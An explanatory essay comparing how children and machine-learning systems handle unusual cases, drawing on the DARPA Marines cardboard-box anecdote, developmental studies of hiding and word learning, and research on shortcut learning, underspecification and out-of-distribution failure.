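# Why machine-learning systems need training on unusual cases that children seem to handle unaided

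## What does it mean for a machine to need training on unusual cases?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Most current systems that recognise pictures, transcribe speech or produce text work this way. Nearly all of them are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose output depends on many adjustable numbers. These systems have long tended to do well on situations that resemble their examples, but they can fail badly on situations that don't. Engineers often respond by collecting examples of the unusual situation and training the system again. Children seem to manage without this. A child who has played hide-and-seek behind curtains and under beds will probably suspect that someone is in a cardboard box if she hears giggling inside it, even if nobody has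 ever hidden in a box before. Researchers disagree about how fundamental this difference is and what causes it.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known example is a military test that Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon policy analyst, recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book about the international competition over AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, was developing a sensor to warn an infantry squad of people approaching. In the fullest retelling, Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the machine to give the engineers training data. On the seventh day, they played a game in which any Marine who could touch the machine without being detected would win.

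A DARPA robot in the middle of a traffic circle failed to detect any of the eight Marines who approached it, according to Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023). Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and one walked mostly hidden behind branches stripped from a fir tree. The press accounts don't describe how the other three approached.

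This is a second-hand anecdote. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, the Army officer who managed DARPA's Squad X programmes, and most people know it from newspaper summaries of a single book page. The summaries differ slightly. Business Insider credits Scharre with the sentence explaining that the system had learned to detect humans walking, while PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* credits Root. Some outlets describe a robot and others a security camera. DARPA has at least partly confirmed the story. A spokesperson told Business Insider that it appeared to refer to "an early prototype test" in the Squad X Core Technologies programme, and that in the next experiment the team's detection exceeded expectations in a much harder environment. The spokesperson gave no date or figures.

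There appears to be no public test record. DARPA's programme page, *Squad X Core Technologies*, lists autonomous threat detection among its aims but reports no results. *Tactical Technology Office* (Tousley, 2017), a briefing to a robotics conference, gives a target accuracy of 0.9 for the squad's sensing equipment. DARPA's budget request, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017), describes live experiments but gives no detection figures. DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) and *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) cover two later rounds of trials with Marines in the California desert, but those trials belonged to a follow-on programme, and neither account mentions a game of evasion.

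The most awkward gap is that no retelling reports a control trial in which a ninth Marine walked normally up to the robot on the seventh day. Everyone who tells the story assumes that the detector would have caught that Marine, and Scharre's explanation depends on it. But a detector with a loose cable would also have missed all eight Marines. The assumption is probably right, since it would be strange to stage the game with a machine that couldn't detect a person walking.

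The sample is also small. Two Marines under one box count as one trial, and the two somersaulters, whom PetaPixel describes as a pair, may count as another, so the eight made perhaps six separate approaches. A detector with a 0.9 chance of catching each approach would miss all six about once in a million tries (0.1⁶). So if Root's account is accurate, the result rules out anything close to the target performance on tricks of this kind. It doesn't show that the detector could never catch them, because a detector with a one-in-three chance of catching each approach would still miss all six about 9% of the time.

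### What training involves

DARPA has not published the detector's design, but a simple version would work roughly as follows. A camera frame reaches the network as a grid of numbers, one or more for each point in the picture. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in successive layers, using adjustable numbers called weights, and produces a single score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the frame has a person in it. If the weights start out random, the initial scores are useless.

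Engineers then gather many frames and label each one "person" or "no person". A training program runs a frame through the network and compares the score with the label. For every weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would have moved the score towards or away from the label, and shifts the weight a small step in the better direction. It repeats this many times across all the frames until the scores mostly match the labels. The engineers then usually freeze the weights and choose a threshold, say 0.5, above which the alarm goes off.

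No one gives the system a definition of a person. Training adjusts the weights until they separate the frames that contain people from the frames that don't. If every person in those frames is upright and walking, an upright outline with swinging legs may be enough to tell them apart, and nothing in the training would then push the weights further. Root gave Scharre a related reason why people are difficult targets: a tank still looks like a tank when it moves, but a person walking looks different from a person standing, and a person with a weapon looks different again.

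This network will still produce a score for a frame of a Marine rolled into a ball, because it produces a score for any grid of numbers. But training never corrected the weights for a case like that, so there is no particular reason for the score to be right.

### Unusual compared with what?

The detector had to handle new frames in any case. A Marine walking past on the seventh day would never match an earlier frame exactly, because the light and the Marine's stride would be different. Generalisation means doing well on cases that were not among the training examples. A network that only stored its examples would be useless because it could not generalise.

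How far a network generalises depends heavily on its training distribution, meaning the range of situations its training examples came from and how often each situation occurs. In the Marines' case, as far as anyone outside DARPA can tell, the examples came from members of one squad walking around in front of one sensor during one week. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, a 2024 survey by computer scientists and cognitive scientists (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues), says that the classical theory of machine learning assumes new cases resemble the training data. Under that assumption, mathematicians can prove that a suitable learning procedure, given enough randomly drawn examples, will usually make few errors on new examples from the same source.

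Without that assumption, the guarantee no longer holds. A case is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike those in the training distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good results on it. Scharre uses the related term "distributional shift" for a change from one set of conditions to another. A system can still succeed in either situation. The somersaulting Marines might have set off the alarm by luck, or because enough of a human outline remained visible as they tumbled.

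Here, "unusual" means unusual relative to the training examples, and this can differ greatly from what people find unusual. A person standing still is an ordinary sight, but could be out-of-distribution for a detector trained only on people walking. Somersaults would be well within the range of a detector trained on film of gymnasts.

Recording more data is the obvious remedy, but it helps only slowly because of the long tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 odd ways of approaching a robot, and each occurs once in 10,000 approaches. Together they make up a tenth of all approaches. If the engineers record 2,000 approaches for training, each oddity has about an 82% chance of never appearing. The training data will therefore lack about 820 of the 1,000, and about one later approach in twelve will be of a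 kind missing from that data. Doubling the number of recordings reduces that only to about one in fifteen.

These figures assume that unusual cases occur by chance. An opponent who wants to get past the robot will pick one on purpose, however rare it is in ordinary life. Scharre made this point to Task & Purpose, saying that the military works in an adversarial environment, where people keep changing what they do.

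Unlike an untrained network, a child who comes across the giggling box already knows that boxes are hollow, that cardboard doesn't laugh, and that people go on existing when they are out of sight. A learner's prior is whatever it knows or assumes before it meets a new task. Ilievski and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no statistical learner without prior knowledge generalises better than any other when results are averaged over every possible distribution. Any learner that generalises beyond its examples, whether child or machine, therefore relies on some assumption about how new cases relate to old ones, and it does well when that assumption fits the world.

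Priors also govern sample efficiency, which is how little new experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A child may learn a new trick from one round of hide-and-seek, where a network might need thousands of labelled frames. But this comparison counts only new experience and leaves out the child's earlier years of looking, crawling and playing. Ilievski and colleagues note that when people generalise from a few samples, they draw on lifelong experience of how nature behaves.

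### Three claims inside one story

People usually tell the story of the box to show that machines lack something that children have. That moral bundles together three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Children carry what they learn in play over to hiding places they have never met.
- Networks fail on such cases unless engineers train them on those cases.
- The failure is a limit of the learning method, and not only the result of a small training set.

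The Marines' game is evidence that networks fail on unusual cases, though only for one prototype trained on six days of walking. It doesn't show that training on those cases fixes the problem. Nobody has reported that the team trained the detector on somersaults and boxes, or that doing so helped. The better result that DARPA's spokesperson mentioned could have come from more varied training, different sensors, or a less inventive opposing team.

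The test can't show whether the learning method or the training data caused the failure, because it used only one method and one training set, six days of Marines on foot. To blame the method, someone would have to use it to train a network on much more varied data and find that the network still failed on tricks absent from that data. A network trained on years of varied video that included children's games might or might not flag a cardboard box sliding across a road.

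Scharre cautioned in an interview with Task & Purpose that the result does not indicate what AI could do in 2023. In the same interview he made a stronger claim, that "there will always be these edge cases". The cardboard-box result falls well short of supporting that claim about learning algorithms in general. The claim is much safer if it means that opponents will always find ways to fool a system, but then it also applies to human sentries, whom soldiers fooled by hiding behind branches long before neural networks existed.

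Ilievski and colleagues make a more serious argument against the method. They say that statistical systems rely on correlations, whereas people look for causes, and that this makes the systems struggle outside their training distribution. But they also say that people generalise well because they have strong common-sense priors that come "through evolution, experience, or both", which leaves the matter more open. If the priors come mostly from experience, a network with enough of the right experience might acquire something similar, and the gap would largely reflect what each learner has seen. If evolution supplied them, engineers may have to build them in, or make up for their absence with far more data than any child gets.

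No children took part. Scharre writes that a human would easily have seen through the tricks, which is surely true of the adults who stood by, since they knew about the game and heard the giggling. No retelling mentions a microphone on the robot, so the giggling, the strongest clue, may never have reached the detector. A child in that traffic circle would have heard it, known about boxes and people, and very likely had some practice at hiding. Only studies of children can show how young a child could be and still suspect the box, and how much of that suspicion comes from earlier games.

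## What do children work out about hiding without being taught, and what do they have to learn?

A seeker who hears giggling from a box has to work out that someone she can't see is making the sound. Infants can make a simple version of this inference before their first birthday, well before anyone could explain hide-and-seek to them. Children take several years longer to learn to hide well, and it isn't clear that they learn either skill from the game.

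### Suspecting an unseen person

Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005), in *Secret Agents*, sat forty 12-month-olds one at a time in front of a small stage. Each infant first handled a red beanbag, to show that it was lifeless. An experimenter out of view then repeatedly threw the beanbag over a low wall onto the stage, until the infant lost interest or had seen ten throws. In the test, the beanbag landed as before and a human arm came onto the stage, from either the side the beanbag had come from or the opposite side.

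Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. The 20 infants who saw the arm looked for 8.1 seconds on average when it came from the side opposite the thrower and 6.1 seconds when it came from the thrower's side, and 16 of them showed this pattern. The other 20 infants saw a toy train roll in instead, and the side it came from made no difference to how long they looked. The infants had apparently inferred that someone threw the beanbag and where that person was.

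Forty 10-month-olds gave the same result, including those who had seen the beanbag but never touched it. The effect disappeared when the flying object was a furry puppet that the infants had already seen jumping about on its own. Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, put the start of such inferences at 7 to 10 months. Muentener and Schulz (2014), in *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, tested a toy that lit up for no visible reason and concluded that two-year-olds look for hidden causes there too. Like a beanbag, a cardboard box can't move itself, so a box creeping across a traffic circle might well puzzle a one-year-old.

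But a two-second difference in looking time is thin evidence about what a child would do. A one-year-old might stare at the creeping box and never think of lifting it. In *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, Hood, Carey and Prasada turned some well-known looking experiments into search games for 153 two-year-olds. In one game, a hidden shelf stopped a falling ball higher up than before, but the children first searched where they had seen the ball during the warm-up. They made the same mistake in two further experiments, one of which used a barrier to sideways movement. The children kept giving the same answer after the conditions changed, which resembles the failure that Scharre attributes to the DARPA detector.

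### Getting out of sight

Peskin and Ardino (2003), in *Representing the Mental World in Children's Social Behavior*, had children aged three to five play hide-and-seek in a fairly natural setting and keep a secret about a surprise. Few three-year-olds, most four-year-olds and almost all five-year-olds succeeded. Children who played well were also more likely to keep the secret, and those who did better at either task tended to do better on tests of theory of mind, the understanding that other people have thoughts and knowledge different from one's own. This makes sense because a hider who calls out "I'm under the bed!" hasn't grasped that the seeker doesn't know where she is. However, Behrend, Girgis and Stevens (2024) describe three- to five-year-olds as far from adult-like in activities that depend on secrecy, including hide-and-seek.

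Moll and Khalulyan point out in *Young children are terrible at hiding* that younger children often "hide" by covering only their face or eyes. Psychologists long took this as a sign of egocentrism, in which the child assumes that everyone else sees what she sees, so if her view is dark, theirs must be too.

Moll and Khalulyan (2017), in *Not See, Not Hear, Not Speak*, tested whether children think they can see an adult who has covered her own eyes. Twenty-four children aged between 3 and about 4½ sat with their eyes uncovered, facing two experimenters. One experimenter covered her eyes with her hands or a black screen while the other asked, "Can you see her?" Children said no about 70% of the time, according to Jarrett (2016), in *A cute mistake kids make about social reciprocity*. They rarely said no when the adult's eyes were uncovered, and the average gap between the two conditions was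 56 percentage points. Ten of the children showed the largest possible gap and eight showed none. The children made similar mistakes, less often, about hearing an adult who had covered her ears (a gap of 34 points) and speaking to one who had covered her mouth (22 points).

To check whether the children had misheard the question as one about what the adult could see, the experimenters asked 24 other preschoolers whether the adult could see *them*. Those children nearly always said, correctly, that she couldn't. They also mostly agreed that they could see an adult who had covered her ears. Moll and Khalulyan conclude that young children treat seeing as mutual, believing they can see someone only if that person can also see them. A child has to think about the other person's view to make this mistake, so she isn't egocentric in the old sense.

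Nobody hid in this experiment, however, and the researchers wrote in their popular account that they still planned to study hiding directly. Children plausibly cover their own eyes in hide-and-seek because they think of seeing as mutual, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The mistake also doesn't suggest that these children would be bad seekers. Moll and Khalulyan expect that a child who denies seeing the adult would still point at her if asked where she was.

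### Hiding a toy

Children can hide objects earlier than they can hide themselves, though only in some ways. In 1978 John Flavell and two colleagues found that 2½-year-olds could hide a toy from someone by moving it behind a screen, but not by putting the screen in front of the toy, even though the result is physically the same.

McGuigan and Doherty (2002) repeated the experiment in *The relation between hiding skill and judgment of eye direction*. Nearly every child could hide the object by moving it. Those who could hide it by moving the screen also tended to be able to say what a person in a picture was looking at, and the correlation was still 0.54 after the researchers allowed for age and scores on a control task. To check that children didn't just prefer handling toys to screens, the researchers tried a dull object with an interesting screen, and moving the object was still easier.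 The ability to judge gaze also develops late. In *A new look at gaze*, Doherty and Anderson (1999) found that only 6% of the two-year-olds and young three-year-olds they tested passed both eye-direction tasks, although over 70% could say what a person was pointing at.

*Preschool development of the concept of line-of-sight* (2026), a conference paper, suggests that young children may rely on a loose sense of what another person is likely to be involved with, rather than thinking about lines of sight. Once an adult is involved with a toy, putting a small screen in front of it doesn't seem to them to end the involvement. In two studies with 144 children, some of the adults put on a blindfold before the toy appeared, so they never became involved with it, and the children then got better at placing the screen.

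Two other studies, with 200 children, used scale models in which a target stood around a corner from a viewer. Young preschoolers judged that the viewer could see it. Three-year-olds still said so even after looking from the viewer's position themselves. Their mistakes were worse with curved corners than with sharp ones, possibly because they had learned about sharp corners from experience. If so, this is a small example of children failing to extend what they learned in familiar places to slightly different ones.

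Three-year-olds look more capable when they have something to gain. In *36-month-olds conceal visual and auditory information from others*, Melis, Call and Tomasello (2010) left children of about three with a half-open box and told them not to look inside until an adult had finished another job. Of the 79 who at first did as they were told, 40 peeked at least once during the session. Only eight peeked while the adult was facing them, even though she was busy with a phone call. More peeked when she turned her back or looked down at her writing, and more still when she left the room. In a second experiment, also without being told to conceal anything, children avoided making a noise when an adult who couldn't see them might have heard it.

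In *Small-scale deceit*, Chandler, Fritz and Hala (1989) put the age lower still. They tested 50 children between 2½ and 5 with a hide-and-seek board game and reported that even the youngest used tricks to mislead an opponent about where something was hidden.

These results can be reconciled with the failures with screens and corners. A child can judge whether it's safe to peek by noticing which way the adult's face is turned, which is much easier than working out whether a straight line runs from the adult's eyes to a toy. A child can also fool someone by moving a piece on a board without having to sit still and quiet in a cupboard. But the results make it hard to name one age at which children "understand hiding".

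### The toy in the model room

The most striking age difference comes from a finding task. Judy DeLoache, a developmental psychologist then at the University of Illinois, built a small model of a furnished room in her laboratory. *Mindful of Symbols*, her article in Scientific American, describes the procedure, and *Dual Representation and Young Children's Use of Scale Models* (DeLoache, 2000) gives the details. An experimenter first shows the child both rooms and holds each piece of miniature furniture against its full-size counterpart. The child then watches the experimenter put a small toy dog, Little Snoopy, somewhere in the model, perhaps behind the tiny couch. The experimenter says that Big Snoopy is hiding in the same place in his big room. The child goes there to look for him, and only the first search counts. Afterwards the child returns to the model to fetch Little Snoopy, which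 shows whether the child still remembers where he was.

The first published experiment, in 1987, compared two groups of 16 children, aged about 2½ and about three. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Game Gives Clues to When Children Achieve Concept*, almost 80% of the older children went straight to the toy in the big room, and fewer than 20% of the younger ones did. Later experiments gave similar figures, and DeLoache puts the usual success rate at 75–90% for three-year-olds and 15–20% for children six months younger.

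The younger children remembered where the small dog was. When DeLoache reduced the model to four separate pieces of furniture and tested eight 2½-year-olds, they found the big toy on 16% of trials but went back and found the little one on 88%.

Her explanation is that the child has to think of the model in two ways at once, as an attractive toy and as something that stands for the room. She calls this dual representation. It led to some odd predictions that turned out to be right. Pictures are duller objects than models, so they should be easier to use, and 2½-year-olds who saw an experimenter point to the hiding place in a picture found the hidden toy nearly 80% of the time. Putting the model behind a window so that children couldn't touch it should also help. In a comparison of 12 children with 8 from an earlier study, the success rate was 54% with the window and 28% without it. Three-year-olds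 who were allowed to play with the model first were worse at finding the hidden toy.

One test removed the need for symbols. DeLoache and two colleagues showed 2½-year-olds a troll doll in a tent and a machine that could supposedly shrink things. Each child waited with the experimenter in another room while the machine was supposedly running, then came back to find a tiny tent where the big one had been. The children went straight to the right place in it when they looked for the doll. *The Credible Shrinking Room* (1997) reports that children who believed in the machine did much better than children who had to treat a model as a symbol of the room.

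So a toddler who fails the standard task can still use what she knows about one hiding place in another, if she believes the two are the same place. She can't yet reliably see that one place stands for another, even when an adult has just explained it. The giggling box doesn't require this, because a box with a person in it isn't a model of anything.

Age is also only part of the explanation. Older children do worse when the furniture in the two rooms looks less alike, when the experimenter explains less, or when they have to wait before searching. In 1994, DeLoache and Donald Marzolf found that 2½-year-olds can succeed on the standard task if they have first succeeded on an easier one. Playing one search game made the children better at another, although both games took place in a laboratory and followed nearly the same rules.

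### New words from a few examples

Children generalise most impressively with words. *Changing Role of Iconicity*, by Namy and colleagues, reports that children say their first words at about 12 or 13 months and can attach a new word to its meaning after very few exposures. In Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett's classic 1978 study, preschoolers began to learn an unfamiliar colour word after an adult slipped it into ordinary conversation.

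Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed in 1988 that a young child who has heard a new word used for one object can apply it to objects she has never seen. If an adult calls an odd U-shaped wooden block a "dax", a child of 2½ will tend to accept other U-shaped things as daxes, whatever they are made of, and to reject wooden blocks of a different shape.

Children's habit of extending a new name to objects of the same shape is at least partly learned. In 2002, Smith and several colleagues, including Landau and Jones, taught toddlers the names of a few kinds of object that differed in shape, and the toddlers then began to extend new names by shape as well. By the time a child picks up a word from one example, she has already heard many names for things and learned from them that a name usually depends on an object's shape.

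In *Learning the generative principles of a symbol system from limited examples*, Yuan, Xiang and colleagues (2020) studied how children learn written numbers, which evolution can't have prepared them for. In the first of two experiments (148 children in all), forty preschoolers with an average age of 4½ spent three days on storybooks and a card game that included numbers with up to four digits. The 54 short learning trials used 36 different numbers, 24 of which came up only once. Nobody explained place value, the rule that makes the 8 in 836 mean eight hundred, but the children got better at matching spoken numbers to written ones, including numbers that weren't in the training.

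Yuan and colleagues think children can generalise from a few examples of numbers largely because spoken and written numbers share many overlapping clues, such as "thirty" going with a 3 and "hundred" with a digit further to the left. None of the clues is perfect, but together they help a child make sense of many unfamiliar numbers before she understands the principle. The researchers also trained an ordinary neural network on similar examples, and it generalised too, so at least in this case generalising didn't require anything peculiar to children. It depended on examples with a helpful structure, which hiding places may lack. A curtain, a hollow tree and a cardboard box share few visible features, and a child has to know about space and bodies to recognise that a person fits inside or behind each of them.

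### What play adds

People tend to assume that play helps children learn. The best-known evidence for this comes from Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz, who reported in 2007 that preschoolers explore a toy more when they have seen it work in a way that leaves its mechanism unclear. If an adult has clearly shown which lever does what, children move on to a new toy sooner. So children's play is sensitive to gaps in what they know, but this doesn't show that what they find out helps them later in other situations.

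Later work complicates even the first point. *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) compared children who needed to fetch an object with children who were fetching one as a game. Those at play took routes that required more effort than necessary, which is strange behavior for anyone trying to gather information efficiently. Chu and Schulz take seriously the idea that setting themselves pointless problems may make children better at solving new ones, but it remains a conjecture.

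One recent experiment connects play with later searching. In *Sleep forms flexible context representations in toddlers* (Bastian, Kurz and colleagues, 2026), 28 children aged 25 to 34 months spent half an hour getting to know two decorated rooms, such as a train station and a zoo. After a nap or a similar time awake, each child hid a puppet in one of four containers in each room and came back five minutes later to find both. Toddlers chose the right container more often than chance whether or not they had slept, but after a nap they were less likely to pick a container that was right for the other room. Those who had spent more of the first half-hour playing with each room's particular objects made fewer of these mistakes, but only after a nap.

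The link with play is weak evidence. It comes from an exploratory analysis and only just passes the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.048). The researchers didn't decide which toddlers played more, so attentive toddlers may have both played more and remembered better. The children were also searching familiar rooms for puppets they had hidden themselves.

### How people fail to generalise

People, like machines, sometimes fail to apply what they have learned to a new situation. In Karen Adolph's studies of infants at the edge of a drop, infants who were used to sitting avoided gaps that were too wide for them when they were sitting. When the same infants had just begun to crawl, they went over the edge of gaps that were just as dangerous. What they had learned about their limits in one posture didn't transfer to the next.

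Older children show a similar pattern with study techniques. In a 1982 experiment described in IntroPsych's *higher cognitive abilities*, researchers taught children to sort objects into categories before memorising them, and the children remembered far more. When they were later given a very similar task, they didn't use the method on their own.

Adults have the same trouble. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization and Distinguish It From Generalization in Machines?* (Thalmann and Schulz, 2025), a review in Current Directions in Psychological Science, collects cases in which people generalise badly, many of them explained by a preference for simple rules. In one experiment, people and rats learned to sort items that varied in two ways. Only one of these mattered in the easy version, while the hard version depended on both and couldn't be solved with a simple rule. With enough training,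 people and rats did equally well on both versions. On new items, the rats did about as well as before, but the people did markedly worse on the hard version, apparently because they had been relying on rules that didn't fit.

People also tend to approximate a curve with a straight line, and they find it hard to stop attending to a feature once it no longer matters. Training on working memory, the ability to hold things in mind for a few seconds, produces large gains on the practised task and little or none on very similar ones.

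Thalmann and Schulz argue that people generalise well immediately when past experience points them to one simple rule about a feature that stands out. When the structure is complicated, people may need thousands of examples, as a machine might. The box in the story is an easy case, because "giggling means there's a person" is a very simple rule and the giggle is the most noticeable thing about the box. The story therefore tests the kind of generalisation people do best, and a child's success with it is weak evidence of how she would cope with an unusual case that had no such obvious clue.

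### From the curtain to the box

None of these studies taught some children to play hide-and-seek in one set of places and then tested whether the game helped them in another. If anyone has run that experiment, it is hard to find. For now, the idea that children apply what they learn in play to new hiding places is a reasonable guess based on studies of other things.

In the closest recent work, *Pre‐Decisional Information Search in 2‐ to 4‐Year‐Olds*, Serko, Li and colleagues (2025) hid a sticker or a feather in one of three boxes. The child could turn over a card that gave the colour, lid picture or shape of the right box. If the boxes differed only in shape, only the shape card was useful. After some training, 86 children played the game with the same boxes and then with a new set whose boxes differed from each other in some other way. Overall, the children tended to choose the useful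 card, but the two-year-olds did so only with the familiar boxes.

The useful card also looked more interesting, since its back showed three different pictures while the others repeated one picture three times. Another 25 two-year-olds succeeded even when the researchers removed that clue, so the children weren't just picking the most interesting card. But they saw the new boxes only minutes after the old ones, in the same game with the same adult. A child who learned about curtains last month and meets a cardboard box today would have to generalize much further.

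A little evidence from adults suggests that hiding and seeking affect each other. *A Game of Hide and Seek* (2015) describes an experiment in which people either hid three items among nine places or searched for items that others had hidden. Those who had hidden items before searching looked further from their starting point and spread their choices more widely. But the participants had decades of experience losing and finding things, and the hiding places stayed the same.

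A proper test would need two- and three-year-olds who had hardly ever played hide-and-seek. Half would learn it with curtains and beds, while the other half played an unrelated game with the same adults for the same length of time. A week later, each child would find a large closed box with a giggle coming from inside, and perhaps a second box playing music, to check that she wasn't just opening any box that made a noise. If only the hide-and-seek players looked for a person, the game would explain the difference. But both groups might well look. Ten-month-olds already infer that an unseen hand threw a flying beanbag, and three-year-olds who have never played hide-and-seek have heard many people laugh, so they may already connect a giggle with a person.

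## Why does a network trained on ordinary cases fail on odd ones?

The cause is easier to trace in neural networks than in children because it follows from how training works. Training lowers the network's average loss, which measures how far its scores are from the right answers. A common loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. This loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

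Engineers then test the finished network on examples they held back, which come from the same distribution as the training examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good result as a guarantee about average performance on future cases from that distribution. A network can perform well on average and still fail on rare cases, both inside the distribution and outside it.

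### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose the Marines' detector could have learned either of two rules, to sound the alarm for an upright shape with moving legs or to sound it for a human being.

| What the camera sees | "Upright shape with moving legs" | "Human being" |
|---|---|---|
| Marine walking | alarm | alarm |
| Empty road | no alarm | no alarm |
| Parked truck | no alarm | no alarm |
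| Marine somersaulting | no alarm | alarm |
| Marine creeping under a box | no alarm | alarm |

A network can't see through cardboard, so "human being" in the second rule is shorthand for whatever calculation gets the right answer from the available clues, such as a boot under the edge of the box or the box's movement.

If the training frames contain only walkers, roads and trucks, the two rules always give the same answer. Their average loss is equal, so training doesn't push the weights from one to the other. Testing on the held-back frames can't show which rule the network has learned, because those frames also contain only walkers, roads and trucks. Adding a million more recordings of walkers wouldn't change this.

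The same thing happens in much simpler models. D'Amour and colleagues describe a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so you can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 1.2 and D = 1. But in this model the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5%. Someone who fitted the early data perfectly could still be wrong about the peak by a factor of 20.

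*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a simple neural network trained on pictures of stars and moons. The network could separate the two by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position, because stars and moons tended to appear in different places. All three rules would pass a test on more pictures of the same kind. The network learned to use position, whereas people use shape.

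### What settles the choice

When the training data fit more than one rule, the learner's built-in preferences often determine which one it learns. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a program that moved around a maze. The program, usually called an agent, learned by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The reward came from reaching a yellow diagonal line. In later mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape. A child of 2½ who has just learned the word "dax" for an object would probably apply it to things of the same shape rather than the same colour.

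Ease of learning also matters. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when it involves simpler features than the real goal, or when it brings reward more often and so provides more feedback to learn from. Swinging legs are a fairly simple pattern, and they would have appeared in almost every frame with a Marine in it.

How a network handles odd cases also depends partly on chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. All 50 networks scored about 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs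 did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones.

Pairs of the networks gave different answers to the same picture 24.5% of the time on ImageNet photographs of 113 kinds of object, and 50.9% of the time on ObjectNet, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in more varied settings and positions. The ObjectNet figure is less striking given that the networks got only about a quarter of those pictures right and there are many possible wrong answers. The pixelated photographs are better evidence that the networks had learned different rules.

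A network can also fail because it relies on a feature that makes it more accurate on its training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer detector that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks were informative, since a doctor may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so ignoring them would have made the detector less accurate on that distribution. Engineers who want to remove such a feature have to accept this loss, whereas if two rules fit the training distribution equally well, they can in principle steer the network to the better one without losing accuracy.

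### Cows, camera traps and elephant skin

The ink marks are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but isn't what makes the answer right. People often illustrate shortcuts with photographs of cows. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed three such photographs to a commercial image recogniser. It identified the cow in a pasture with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another seaside photograph its closest label was "mammal".

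That work has stronger evidence than the three photographs. It comes from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Beery and colleagues trained a network on 13,553 images from ten places in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures from the same places on other days and from nine new places in the same region with much the same animals. The network misidentified 19.1% of the animals at the familiar places and 41.0% at the new ones.

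When they trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%. So the surroundings accounted for many of the mistakes, but moving to a new place still more than doubled the error rate. Lighting and camera type also varied between sites, and the crops kept a little background, so the experiment doesn't isolate scenery as the cause. Researchers still use these pictures to test whether wildlife recognisers work in unfamiliar regions, most recently in *WildIng* (2026).

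A second well-known shortcut is texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to networks trained on ImageNet. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network.

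The training photographs seem to have been largely responsible for networks' reliance on texture. A modified network that could only combine evidence from patches nine pixels wide included the right label in its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, against 93% for the full network. If small patches are enough for most photographs, training does little to make a network learn whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained ResNet-50 again from the start. The retrained network classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, which showed that the same learning method could pick up shape once the easier clue was gone.

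But the original network may have used something other than texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticize the earlier test because the mixed pictures had texture across the background as well as on the object, and because people answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes. They instead removed one kind of clue at a time. With fine texture smoothed away, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys the shapes of parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62%.

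Shuffled squares look like nothing in ImageNet, so part of the drop in this test may come from unfamiliarity rather than a reliance on the shapes of parts. Still, the old claim that these networks classify by texture and ignore shape now looks too simple. The gap between 28% and 62% suggests that much of the weakness came from the training recipe, since the network's design hadn't changed.

### One kind of noise at a time

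An experiment with distorted pictures helps explain why engineers seem to have to add odd cases one by one. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) asked people and networks to sort pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. They distorted the pictures in twelve ways, including blur, rotation, low contrast and random noise, and showed each one to people for a fifth of a second. Three standard networks trained on clean photographs did about as well as people when the colours were changed, but worse with nearly every other distortion, often by a wide margin.

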